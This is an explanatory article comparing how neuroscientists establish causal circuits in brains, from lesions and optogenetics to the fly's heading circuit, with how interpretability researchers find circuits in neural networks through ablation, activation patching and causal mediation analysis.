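# Causal circuits and modules in brains and artificial neural networks

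## What is a causal circuit, in a brain and in an artificial network?

A circuit is a set of components, and the connections among them, that carry out an identifiable computation or behaviour. Neuroscientists look for circuits in nervous systems, where the components are nerve cells. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what trained artificial networks do by studying their internal computations, look for circuits in vision and language models, where the components are numbers that a computer calculates. In a causal circuit, changing any component changes the behaviour. During almost any behaviour, far more components are active than meet this condition, and most methods in both fields are designed to distinguish the causal components from the others that are active.

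### Neurons, units and transformers

A biological neuron collects signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends brief electrical pulses along another fibre, the axon. The axon meets the next cell at a synapse. A pulse that arrives there releases chemical messengers, which cross a narrow gap, bind to receptors on the receiving cell and make that cell more likely to fire (excitation) or less likely (inhibition). Many neurons receive signals from thousands of cells and send signals to thousands, and the human brain has trillions of synapses, according to *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026), a survey of brain mapping.

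For each input to the network, an artificial neuron, or unit, has one number called its activation. To calculate it, the computer multiplies each of the unit's own inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A positive weight acts roughly like an excitatory synapse, and a negative weight like an inhibitory one. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes its inputs from the one before. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit the training data, so programmers don't choose the weights themselves.

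Most language models use a layered design called the transformer. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which runs through all the layers. Every layer reads from this stream and adds its results back in. Attention heads move information between tokens. For each token, a head calculates how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted mixture of what it reads from them to the token's stream. MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons are ordinary units that work on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token.

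### Active during a behaviour, or a cause of it

The knee-jerk reflex is a standard example of a small circuit, and *Neural Circuits* (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001) traces it cell by cell. A tap below the kneecap stretches the extensor muscle in the thigh, which makes a sensory neuron in the muscle fire faster. The sensory neuron's axon runs to the spinal cord and excites the extensor's motor neuron, so the muscle contracts and the leg kicks. The same axon also excites an interneuron, a cell with only local connections, which inhibits the motor neuron of the opposing flexor muscle. Electrode recordings show the sensory neuron, the interneuron and the extensor's motor neuron firing faster, and the flexor's motor neuron firing more slowly.

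The sensory neuron also sends its signal up to the brain, as the textbook figure in Macmillan's *The knee-jerk reflex* shows, so the person notices what is happening. Neurons along that route fire with every kick, but the spinal cord completes the kick without them.

Three units are enough to copy the arrangement. Let *x* be the strength of the tap. A sensory unit has the activation S = max(0, *x*), a motor unit has M = max(0, 2S), and a unit on the way to the brain has B = max(0, 3S). The size of the kick is *y* = 1·M + 0·B. For a tap of strength 1:

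| What the experimenter does | S | M | B | Kick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Sets B to 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sets M to 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sets S to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sets M to 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

An observer who only recorded activations might well pick B as the cause, because it is the most active unit and the kick equals two thirds of B at every strength of tap. A probe, which is a simple model trained to read a variable out of neural activity, could predict the kick from B without error. The lower rows of the table show interventions, deliberate changes to a component made to see what follows, and these rule B out. Setting a unit to zero is an ablation, the counterpart of a lesion in a brain. Neuroscientists can also silence cells with light, and interpretability researchers can swap in the value that a unit takes on a different input. The interventions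 here show that the causal pathway, the route along which a change in one component reaches the output, runs from the tap through S and M to the kick.

Real systems also contain units like B. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note that a decoder can recover the category of a seen object from activity across much of the human visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise it. Similarly, language models encode linguistic properties that their training task does not require. Hu and colleagues also warn against inferring too much from a successful ablation. Removing either S or M abolishes the kick, which shows that both units are causally relevant but not what each one does. The other columns help distinguish their roles, because removing S also silences B, while removing M does not affect it. A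 claim about a component's role has to predict such side effects.

### Pathways and mechanisms

Biologists use "pathway" and "mechanism" almost interchangeably in casual speech, and many philosophers have treated pathways as a kind of mechanism. Lauren Ross (2018), in *Causal Concepts in Biology*, argues that the two are different. On her account, a mechanism is like a clock or a car engine, with parts inside a whole. Descriptions of a mechanism give a lot of causal detail, using verbs of force and motion such as "bind" and "splice", and its boundary depends on the one effect it is meant to explain. A pathway is more like a road map. It is a fixed sequence of causal steps along which something flows, such as a signal, blood or energy. Descriptions of a pathway leave out most of the detail and show that one thing is connected to another without saying how.

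Researchers therefore study mechanisms and pathways differently. To find a mechanism, a researcher picks an effect and "drills down" into the parts that produce it. To find pathways, a researcher "expands out" from a set of entities, maps their connections before choosing an effect, and then uses the map to investigate many questions. Ross argues that a pathway is more than an unfinished mechanism, because biochemists consider the whole pathway of glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar, to have been discovered in the 1930s, yet according to a standard textbook, it is doubtful that anyone has the complete mechanism of even one enzyme.

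Glennan (2025), in *On Mechanisms, Pathways, and their Models*, replies that Ross has confused the causal structure of the world with scientists' models of it. On Glennan's deliberately permissive definition, a mechanism is any collection of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for a phenomenon. A pathway meets that definition if it is a process, but not if it is a lasting structure such as a blood vessel. Ross and Bassett (2024), in *Causation in neuroscience*, object to definitions this broad. If every causal system is a mechanism, they reason, then calling a system a mechanism adds nothing to calling it causal. Some neuroscientists use the word even more broadly, applying it to mere correlates of a mental state.

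This dispute is partly about words, but the distinction between a pathway and a mechanism helps in judging a circuit diagram. In the toy network, "tap, S, M, kick" is a pathway. The weights and the rule that clips negative sums to zero are the mechanism in the narrow sense, as vesicles, receptors and ion channels are for the reflex. Many of the circuits that interpretability researchers publish fall between the two. Like mechanisms, they are relative to one chosen output, but they often show which component feeds which and give much less detail about how.

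### Two histories with the same turns

Modern neuroscience started from the single cell. In 1873 Camillo Golgi found a stain that coloured individual neurons at random, and Santiago Ramón y Cajal used it to draw neurons and argue that they form directional pathways. The idea that the neuron is the structural and functional unit of the nervous system became known as the neuron doctrine. Twentieth-century physiologists then found cells that respond selectively to an oriented bar or to a face, and some proposed that such cells explain how the brain represents objects. Later work moved to population codes, in which many cells jointly carry a piece of information, and then to dynamics, the way a population's activity changes over time. According to Hu and colleagues, each move broke a vague question, such as how the brain recognizes objects, into narrower ones about what the cells represent, how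 the information is organised and how other cells read it out.

Interpretability repeated the first half of this in about a decade. Early studies looked for single units in vision networks that respond to recognisable things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces this habit to the neuron doctrine. Researchers found such units, and manipulating some of them affected what the network did. But a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much the network's performance depended on it, and many units responded to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues add that attention heads have the same problem and that whole layers are too coarse a division. So researchers turned to features, which are properties of the input or of the model's own reasoning that the network represents, often as directions in activation space. This space has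 one axis for each unit in a layer, so a direction is a fixed weighted combination of units. Circuits connect features or components into a computation.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, set out the programme for studying circuits in *Zoom In* (2020). They asked what would happen if researchers treated every neuron, and even every weight, as worth investigating, and spent thousands of hours tracing them, much as early microscopists had looked at cells. They made three claims, which they labelled speculative: features are the basic unit of a network, weights join features into circuits that people can study rigorously, and similar features and circuits form in different models. They called the third claim universality.

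Olah and colleagues' best case was a family of curve detectors in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of roughly 60 pixels at one orientation, and together the units cover all orientations. Some of the evidence came from classic methods in visual neuroscience, such as showing the units synthetic curves and rotating the images. Other evidence came from the weights. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects an earlier, cruder curve detector to a later one, and the strong positive weights in the grid lie along a curve. Detectors for opposing orientations inhibit each other. Olah and colleagues then set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following their own account of how it works, and got units that behaved much like the originals. This is strong evidence for one small circuit. Their evidence for universality, which they called anecdotal, was only a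 couple of low-level features that recurred in a handful of vision models.

Not everyone expected studying the weights to be useful. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network has millions of weights. They conjectured that in brains, too, the rules of development and learning may be far easier to understand than the tuning and connections they produce. Olah is more hopeful in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, comparing a network's parameters to a compiled program, which engineers can reverse-engineer even though it is unreadable at first sight. However, a compiled program usually comes from source code with named variables, and researchers still have to find out whether trained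 weights have anything equivalent.

### Neurons with more than one meaning

One unit in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues call such units polysemantic. These units are a serious obstacle to reading circuits. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

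Their explanation was superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. They had observed it in InceptionV1, where one layer contains a clean car detector that responds to wheels below and windows above, and the next layer spreads the car feature over units that mainly detect dogs. Since cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can still distinguish them. Superposition is possible because an *n*-dimensional space has only *n* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones.

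In a simple example, two neurons represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present, the readout is 1 along its own direction and −1/2 along each of the other two, and the network usually sets negative values to 0. When two features are present at once, each reads only 1/2, so this arrangement works as long as the features rarely occur together.

Neuroscientists had found something similar in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task. Many cells there show mixed selectivity, which a 2022 review, *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, defines as a neuron's capacity to encode a combination of variables. The mixing is mostly non-linear. Suppose one cell signals *a*, another signals *b*, each 0 or 1, and a downstream cell should fire when exactly one of them is 1. It can't do this by applying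 a threshold to a weighted sum of the two signals, even if a third cell signals *a* + *b*. The problem is solvable if the third cell instead fires only when both are 1, because *a* + *b* − 2*ab* is 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. More generally, *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex* (2014) explains that non-linear mixing raises the number of dimensions of the population's activity, and that the number of distinctions a simple linear readout can make grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

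Superposition and mixed selectivity give different reasons why one neuron may respond to several features. Superposition uses fewer neurons to represent features but causes interference between them, while mixed selectivity uses extra dimensions to make later readout easier. Recording one cell with several preferred stimuli does not show which explanation applies. In either case, the target for intervention may be a direction or a subspace (a set of directions) across many neurons.

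### What a researcher can get at

Chris Olah's short essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists reasons why artificial networks should be easier to understand than brains, though he disclaims much knowledge of neuroscience. A researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise or synapses tiring, and can return later to the same, unchanged neurons. Laboratories around the world can study the same network, so when one group identifies a unit as a car detector, the others can use that finding. A neuroscientist loses access to a cell when the probe comes out or the animal dies, and living neurons change in the meantime because learning alters the synapses (plasticity).

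Researchers can also read the connections in an artificial network, and their strengths, directly. Brain mappers have to cut tissue into slices about a thousandth as thick as a hair and trace the fibres through electron microscope images. The first such map, of a worm with about 300 neurons, took a decade, and the largest human samples, at around a cubic millimetre, are a millionth of a brain. Jain and Lichtman stress that even a perfect wiring map would omit a great deal, including the physiological strengths of the synapses. Dopamine, serotonin and other modulators can reconfigure a circuit without any structural change that standard microscopy would detect. The fruit fly may have more than a thousand types of neuron, each with its own connection rules, whereas a transformer is built from a few kinds of part repeated many times.

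Another advantage of artificial networks is that they can have fewer distinct neurons to study, which applies best to image networks. Convolutional networks reuse the same weights at every position in the picture, so the early vision layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, few enough for one person to look at them all. The human primary visual cortex has about 150 million neurons. Transformers also reuse weights across tokens, but a large language model still has millions of distinct MLP neurons, so the advantage is smaller.

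Studying a brain differs most from studying an artificial network in the interventions available. Optogenetics lets neuroscientists switch cells off or force them to fire. In an artificial network, researchers can do this to any unit and can also edit single weights. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* mentions an experiment in which ablating certain features blinded a game-playing agent to one enemy but left its other skills intact. In another technique, feature visualization, researchers start from random noise and adjust an image until a chosen neuron responds strongly. Olah values this technique because the final image contains only what raised the neuron's activation. Hu and colleagues are more skeptical, citing work in which such images showed compelling structure but were only weakly tied to the computation they were supposed to explain.

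Recurrence in brains adds a difficulty that the 2021 list does not cover, because activity loops back within and between regions. In one experiment, experimenters briefly silenced a motor planning area in one hemisphere of mice preparing a delayed movement, and the pattern of activity soon recovered. When they silenced the area in both hemispheres, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the delay. Each side could apparently restore the other, so silencing only one would have made the area look less important than it is. A transformer processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last, so it has no such loops within the pass, though later layers can still compensate for a missing part.

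It is less certain how much this access improves understanding. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for decades, and in 2021 a team completed eight more after two years of work, but according to Jain and Lichtman, biologists still lack a synthesis that connects the animal's genes, development and wiring to its behaviour.

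## How do neuroscientists show that a circuit causes a behaviour?

A wiring diagram shows which cells could affect which others. To learn which cells produce a behaviour, neuroscientists have to change the activity of some of them and watch what the animal does. Their tools differ in how many cells they reach and how long the change lasts, and both affect what neuroscientists can conclude from a result.

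### Lesions, drugs, currents and light

The oldest tool is the permanent lesion. Surgeons can cut, suck out or burn away tissue, but this also destroys axons that only pass through the area. Toxins such as ibotenic acid are more selective, according to *A robust role for motor cortex*, because they kill cell bodies and leave passing axons intact. If an animal permanently loses a behaviour, the behaviour depended on the missing area or on something the lesion damaged indirectly. For example, in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025), mice with lesions of the primary visual cortex (V1) also lost many neurons in the visual part of the thalamus, a relay deeper in the brain. If the behaviour survives, either the area was irrelevant or another area has taken over. Researchers can learn more from two lesions with opposite effects,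 a pattern called double dissociation.

Researchers can use drugs to change a brain area's activity temporarily. Muscimol imitates GABA, an inhibitory messenger found throughout the cortex. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* describes how muscimol sharply reduces or abolishes the firing of every type of neuron near the injection. The effect lasts for hours, so researchers can compare the same animal's behaviour on days with and without the drug. A deficit on drug days supports the claim that the behaviour needs normal activity in that area, at least before the brain has had time to adapt. Because the drug spreads through the tissue, researchers have to estimate how far it reaches.

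Electrical microstimulation adds activity by passing a small current through an electrode, which makes a cluster of neurons fire, typically for less than a second. *Predicting the effect of micro-stimulation on macaque prefrontal activity* gives the example of the visual area MT in monkeys, where stimulating cells that prefer one direction of motion changes the direction the animal perceives. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* describes a similar experiment on hearing. Stimulating one auditory area biased monkeys towards the category that matched the preferred frequency of the stimulated cells, but stimulating a neighbouring area did not have this effect. Such a specific bias is good evidence that activity in the area can influence the decision, but the animal may not normally rely on that activity.

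In optogenetics, researchers give a chosen type of cell the gene for a light-sensitive protein, then use light to excite or silence those cells within milliseconds. Quintana and colleagues silenced V1 directly, with a protein that shuts down excitatory cells under blue light, and indirectly, by exciting inhibitory cells that suppress their neighbours. Researchers can turn the light on in only some trials and compare them with the other trials in the same session. They can also turn it on during only one phase of a task. A deficit is then evidence that the behaviour needs those cells during that phase. If activating the cells triggers the behaviour, their activity is enough to start it, given the state of the rest of the brain at the time.

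One type of cell in area A may send axons to both B and C. To silence only the projection to B, researchers put the light-sensitive protein in the cells of A, wait for it to spread along the axons, and illuminate only the endings in B. Signals to C continue, so a deficit is evidence that the behaviour depends on the projection from A to B, rather than just on A as a whole. In March 2026, Neuroscience News reported an optogenetic tool that can activate or silence specific long-range connections in the primate brain.

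### The fly's compass

The fruit fly's heading circuit is one of the best examples of what these tools can achieve when researchers also know the wiring. The ellipsoid body is a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the fly's brain, and each compass cell (E-PG neuron) has its input branches in one of its 16 wedges. At any moment, the active compass cells form a single bump of activity on the ring, which moves round as the fly turns. *Ring Attractor Dynamics Emerge from a Spiking Model* (Kakaria and de Bivort, 2017) summarises early recordings in which the bump followed a landmark, persisted without one, and locked on to one landmark when there were two. Theorists had already proposed networks that behave this way, called ring attractors, in which the strength of the connection between two cells depends on how far apart they are around the ring.

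These recordings were correlational, and they did not show how the bump tracks a fly's turns in the dark. Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017), in *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, found a candidate mechanism in the anatomy. The compass cells send their output to the left and right halves of a second structure, the protocerebral bridge. There, cells called P-EN neurons appear to receive the signal and carry it back to a neighbouring position on the ring. P-EN axons from the left half of the bridge arrive slightly clockwise of the compass cells that supply them, and those from the right half slightly counterclockwise.

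If a left turn excites the left P-EN cells more than the right ones, the left cells excite the compass cells just clockwise of the bump, and the bump moves clockwise. That is the correct direction, because a compass needle also swings clockwise relative to its case when the person holding it turns left. When the fly walks straight, the left and right P-EN cells excite the compass cells equally, and the bump stays where it is.

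Turner-Evans and colleagues tested this account in flies that walked in the dark on a ball floating on air, with their heads fixed under a microscope. The difference in activity between the left and right P-EN cells correlated with the fly's turning speed (0.65 on average in ten flies), while forward speed had little effect. Electrode recordings from 12 single cells also showed that left and right cells prefer opposite turns. On average, the cells fired 5.6 more spikes per second during fast turns in their preferred direction than during fast turns the other way, though this varied a lot between cells. The team also used light to test the connections between P-EN and compass cells, and recorded both at once to see whether the P-EN bump on the ring runs ahead of the compass bump during a turn, as it should if the account is right. The results supported most of their assumptions, though their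 working model also needed inhibition that loops back through the circuit.

The researchers gave the P-EN cells a mutant protein that blocks the release of chemical messengers when the fly is warm. This intervention showed that the compass cells' activity depends on P-EN input. Other experiments showed that flies need the compass cells' activity to hold an arbitrary heading as they walk or fly, according to *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*. *Building a functional connectome of the Drosophila central complex* (Franconville, Beron and Jayaraman, 2018) extended the connection tests to 70 pairs of cell types across the region, stimulating one type in each pair and imaging the other.

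The blocking experiment would have been weak evidence on its own, because the compass might also fail if the P-EN cells only supplied it with steady excitation. But steady excitation would not explain why the left and right cells prefer opposite turns, or why their axons are shifted in opposite directions. The heading circuit is also a favourable case. The neuroscientist Timothy Behrens, interviewed in Mitchell's *Reverse engineering neural circuits*, counts it among the real successes of computational neuroscience. He attributes such successes to the problem having few dimensions and being so basic to survival that evolution may have built the solution into the wiring.

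### When silencing and lesions disagree

Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* reported that Bence Ölveczky's laboratory at Harvard discovered, partly by accident, that silencing experiments can mislead. The group had trained rats to press a lever in a precise rhythm. Silencing the motor cortex with muscimol ruined the performance, which would normally count as evidence that the skill needs the motor cortex. But one injection damaged a rat's cortex, so Ölveczky decided to destroy the area with a toxin and see what happened. Ten days later, with no practice in between, the rat still pressed the lever correctly.

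Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) made the comparison systematically in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*. Their rats had to press twice, 700 milliseconds apart. In five rats, 100 nanolitres of muscimol severely disrupted the timing and the paw movements, even though the drug directly affected a much smaller volume than the group's earlier lesions, which had left the skill intact. In another five rats, exciting the motor cortex with light for as little as 50 milliseconds also disrupted the presses. The same light caused no visible movement in resting rats.

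The team next studied zebra finches, because the circuit for their song is well mapped. A small area called Nif excites another called HVC, which is thought to generate the timing of the song. Five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides began singing again two days later, and their songs were much as before. They had not sung during those two days, so they could not have relearned the songs by practice. In five other birds, injecting muscimol into Nif reduced the song to something like the babbling of a young finch, or of an adult without HVC. The same dose injected a fraction of a millimetre higher, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug was probably not acting by leaking into HVC.

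Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while destroying Nif on one side with an electric current, to see what happens in the first hours after a lesion. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, HVC's background activity collapsed and then recovered over several hours. The birds sang again after little more than an hour on average, and some of these first songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during song was back to normal by the third. Birds that lost more of Nif showed larger changes in HVC activity, so the current itself was unlikely to be responsible.

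Neurons can adjust their own sensitivity to keep their activity near its usual level, a process called homeostasis. Otchy and colleagues simulated HVC as a chain of cells, each triggering the next. Without Nif's excitation, activity in the chain slowed down and often died out before the end, but it recovered once the cells lowered their firing thresholds. After the lesion, real songs also slowed and broke off early, then recovered. This pattern fits homeostasis well, though the team could not exclude other mechanisms.

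### Instructive and permissive roles

Geneticists distinguish genes that carry the information for a process from genes that only allow it to happen, and Otchy and colleagues proposed the same distinction for circuits. An instructive circuit contributes information or computation that the behaviour needs and the system can't get elsewhere. A permissive circuit has to be active during the behaviour but contributes no essential information.

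A single artificial neuron can illustrate the difference. Suppose it receives a signal *s*, which is 0 or 1, and a steady input *t* = 1, and fires when *s* + *t* is above 1.5, which happens exactly when *s* is 1. Removing *t* silences the neuron, even though *t* carries no information about *s*. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 then makes the neuron work as before. If *s* is removed instead, only the constant *t* remains, so the neuron fires either always or never, and no new threshold can restore the lost information.

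On this account, Nif is permissive for adult song and the motor cortex for the practised lever press. Each may be instructive for something else, since rats need the motor cortex to learn the lever task, and Nif supplies HVC with auditory signals that young birds need to imitate a song. Ölveczky told Scientific American that techniques such as optogenetics may show that a circuit can perform a function without showing that it normally does. Wolff and Ölveczky (2018) later reviewed the assumptions behind such work in *The promise and perils of causal circuit manipulations*, and argued that the difficulty arises in systems that distribute a function over a large network.

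Recovery after a lesion does not prove that an area was permissive, because a second instructive area may have taken over its role. *Methods matter* gives an example from the control of rapid eye movements. An area in the frontal cortex and another in the midbrain both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that drive the eyes. Animals that lose only one of these areas have a temporary deficit, but those that lose both have a lasting one.

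### Two hemispheres that restore each other

Researchers can apply the same logic with reversible silencing. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) did this in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning* and found that each side of the mouse's motor planning area can restore the other. Hu and colleagues list three explanations that the experiment had to distinguish: each hemisphere sustains its own activity, both hold redundant copies of the plan, or each depends on the other. The area recovered after one side was silenced. When both sides were silenced, it had not recovered by the end of the delay, though it should have if each hemisphere could recover by itself. The results suggest two coupled and partly redundant modules. Either side can maintain the plan, and the connection between them lets an undisturbed side correct a disturbed one.

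In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) found that this arrangement differs between mice. The mice felt the position of a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds and then licked left or right. The researchers silenced one hemisphere while recording from both, and measured how much of the difference in activity between lick-left and lick-right trials remained in the other hemisphere. In some mice, each hemisphere kept most of this difference when the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere abolished the difference in the right, while silencing the right had little effect on the left. The hemisphere that received the touch signal tended to be dominant, and the asymmetry reversed in mice trained with the pole on the other side.

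On average, silencing one side during the delay had little effect on behaviour, reducing correct responses from 83.9% to 77.3%. However, recovery was good where the undisturbed side had retained the plan and poor where it had not. Both hemispheres normally carried the same information, but this redundancy was enough for good recovery only if the information on one side survived a disturbance on the other.

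Compensation can also develop over days. Sato found in *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex* that silencing one side of a frontal area impaired eye movements on the first day, but much less after several days of repeated silencing. Silencing both sides then eliminated the recovered movements.

### Is "necessary and sufficient" an explanation?

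Neuroscientists often describe a circuit as necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. *Advancements in the Quest to Map, Monitor, and Manipulate Neural Circuitry* gives the usual interpretation, in which silencing a circuit tests whether it is necessary and activating it tests whether it is sufficient. By this standard, the songbird brain area Nif is necessary for song when tested twenty minutes after an injection of muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, but not when tested two days after a lesion.

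In *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, Gomez-Marin objects that these experiments only establish counterfactual dependence, meaning that the behaviour would have been different if the circuit's activity had been different. Understanding how a brain produces behaviour is a much larger goal, and Gomez-Marin thinks neuroscientists have replaced it with establishing counterfactual dependence without noticing. Gomez-Marin therefore calls it "at best, misleading" to say that a "necessary and sufficient" circuit explains a behaviour.

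The word "sufficient" is part of the problem, because activating neurons causes a behaviour only when many other conditions also hold. The notes to *Causal Circuit Explanations of Behavior* quote the philosopher Ernest Nagel's example of a woman who lights a room by turning a switch. The light also depends on many conditions that nobody mentions. An essay in The Transmitter points out that experimenters who activate a brain area rarely know how neuromodulators such as dopamine have set the circuits downstream. If those circuits were set differently, the same activation might have a different effect.

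Gomez-Marin also notes that experimenters define "necessary and sufficient" by the same method they use to demonstrate it, and that almost anything measurable can count as a "behaviour" under this method. A researcher could therefore show that a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour without knowing what the animal was trying to do. Gomez-Marin recommends searching for principles of behaviour and treating causes as circular, since an animal's actions change what it senses next. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* is more conciliatory, and recommends using neural interventions to test causality and careful study of behaviour to provide understanding.

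The objection is convincing as a point about the phrase. It applies well to experiments in which researchers switch off one circuit and report that a behaviour stopped, but less well to the fly's compass, where the account predicts which cells should respond to which turn and which way the bump should move.

### Telling rival accounts apart

Even without a wiring diagram, researchers can vary the size, duration and timing of an intervention so that rival accounts predict different results. Quintana and colleagues varied the duration. They trained mice to detect faint visual patterns and first silenced V1 briefly on a third of trials, which sharply reduced performance. They then silenced V1 for whole sessions of about an hour on six consecutive days. By the first full day, the 13 mice had largely recovered. So far V1 resembled Nif, because brief silencing caused a severe deficit but performance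 recovered when the silencing lasted.

In the third stage, Quintana and colleagues returned to brief silencing, and the deficit came back on the first day. Brief silencing should no longer have caused a deficit if V1 had been permissive and a downstream area had adjusted its sensitivity to work without it, or if the mice had permanently switched to another circuit. They conclude that V1 is instructive and is the circuit that mice use by default, while other areas can substitute for it when it is continuously unavailable.

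If any homeostatic adjustment had worn off before the third stage because V1 was active between sessions, the mice should also have started each long session badly. But their hit rates in the first fifth of a session were about the same as at the end of the previous one. The evidence that other areas took over is weaker, because the mice may have learned to use V1's remaining signal. In separate recordings, continuous light suppressed V1's firing by about three quarters.

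In one set of experiments, researchers used light to reactivate cells in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, that had been active when mice explored a harmless box. At the same time, they gave the mice shocks in a different box. The mice later froze in fear in the harmless box. The researchers concluded that the cells stored a memory of the harmless box, but in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, Mace (2025) counts at least six possible functions that fit the result, including indexing a memory stored elsewhere and keeping similar memories apart.

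A later group inhibited the dentate gyrus at different stages of fear learning. Inhibiting it during training impaired learning, but inhibiting it during recall did not stop the mice from remembering. When the group inhibited it during mice's first visit to a similar, harmless box, they froze more than other mice did, which suggests that the area helps to distinguish places. These experiments narrowed down the area's possible functions, but only because the researchers had decided beforehand which functions to compare. Mace considers that choice partly arbitrary and, for now, unavoidable.

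The neuroscientist Mehrdad Jazayeri suggests a test in the Simons Foundation's *In Search of the Cogwheels of the Brain*. If researchers can predict how a perturbation will alter behaviour, they are probably working at the right scale. If the animal does something strange and unexpected, they have probably disturbed only part of a functional unit. Jazayeri also advises recording normal activity first and keeping perturbations close to it. If neuron A is usually quiet when neuron B is active, forcing both to fire together may produce behaviour that is very hard to interpret.

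## How are circuits found in artificial networks?

Interpretability researchers can set any activation in a network to any value and rerun the network as often as they like. The difficulty is deciding which of many thousands of components to change, and what values to give them. In most studies, researchers begin with a narrow behaviour and pairs of inputs that differ in one respect. They choose a number that measures the behaviour, intervene on the components, and keep those whose interventions change the number. They then check whether the components they kept can produce the behaviour without the rest.

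### From a behaviour to a score

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the obvious wrong one is "John", the subject. For each sentence, the researchers made a second sentence with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice and no answer is clearly right. Everything else is the same, so any difference in a component's activation between the two sentences comes from the names or their repetition.

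Just before a transformer produces probabilities, it gives every possible next token a number called a logit. The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small's average difference between the right and wrong names was 3.56, which corresponds to a ratio of about 35 to 1, and it gave the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A component that makes all names more likely raises both logits equally, so it doesn't affect the difference.

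### Causal mediation analysis

Statisticians use causal mediation analysis when a cause may act by more than one route. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, and the aspirin also affects their disease. The drug then has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin, which is the mediator. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues applied this idea to gender bias in language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). They treated a change to the input as the cause and a neuron or attention head as the mediator.

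In one worked example, a language model continues "The nurse said that" with "he" 3.1% of the time and "she" 22.4% of the time, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The total effect is the proportional change, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. To measure the direct effect, the researchers change "nurse" to "man" but hold a neuron at its value for "nurse". To measure the indirect effect, they leave "nurse" in place and set the neuron to its value for "man".

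Researchers can run a model on the same sentence under any number of interventions, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Vig and colleagues found that much of the gender effect passed through relatively few components. The direct and indirect effects also added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the model is nonlinear.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, organise the whole field of causal interpretability around this kind of measurement. Let *L* be the score, *x* the input, *a* the component's normal activation and *a*′ the value that replaces it. Then

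effect = *L*(*x* | do(*a* = *a*′)) − *L*(*x*),

where "do" means that the researcher sets the value deliberately. The methods below differ mainly in where *a*′ comes from and how far its influence can spread.

### What to put in place of an activation

In zero ablation, *a*′ is 0. In mean ablation, it is the component's average activation over a reference set of inputs. In resample ablation, it is the component's activation on a different input. Suppose a component has an activation of 6 on the original sentence, 4 on the partner sentence and 5 on average, and the score is 2*a* − 8:

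| Intervention | Activation | Score | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | – |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −8 | −12 |
| Mean ablation | 5 | 2 | −2 |
| Resample ablation | 4 | 0 | −4 |

Ten of the twelve points lost under zero ablation come from removing the component's usual level of 5, which carries no information about this particular sentence. Later layers may rely on that level, and Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results. Mean ablation removes only what varies across the reference set, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over the sentences with three unrelated names. The original sentences always repeat a name, so averaging over those would have preserved the information that a name occurs twice.

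Activation patching replaces an activation with its value on a different input. Researchers can put values from the other input into the original run to test whether the behaviour depends on the original values. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats this as equivalent to resample ablation. They can also put original values into the run on the other input to test whether those values are enough to restore the behaviour. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) notes that researchers patch whole layers, attention heads or single neurons, and that these are all special cases of patching a subspace.

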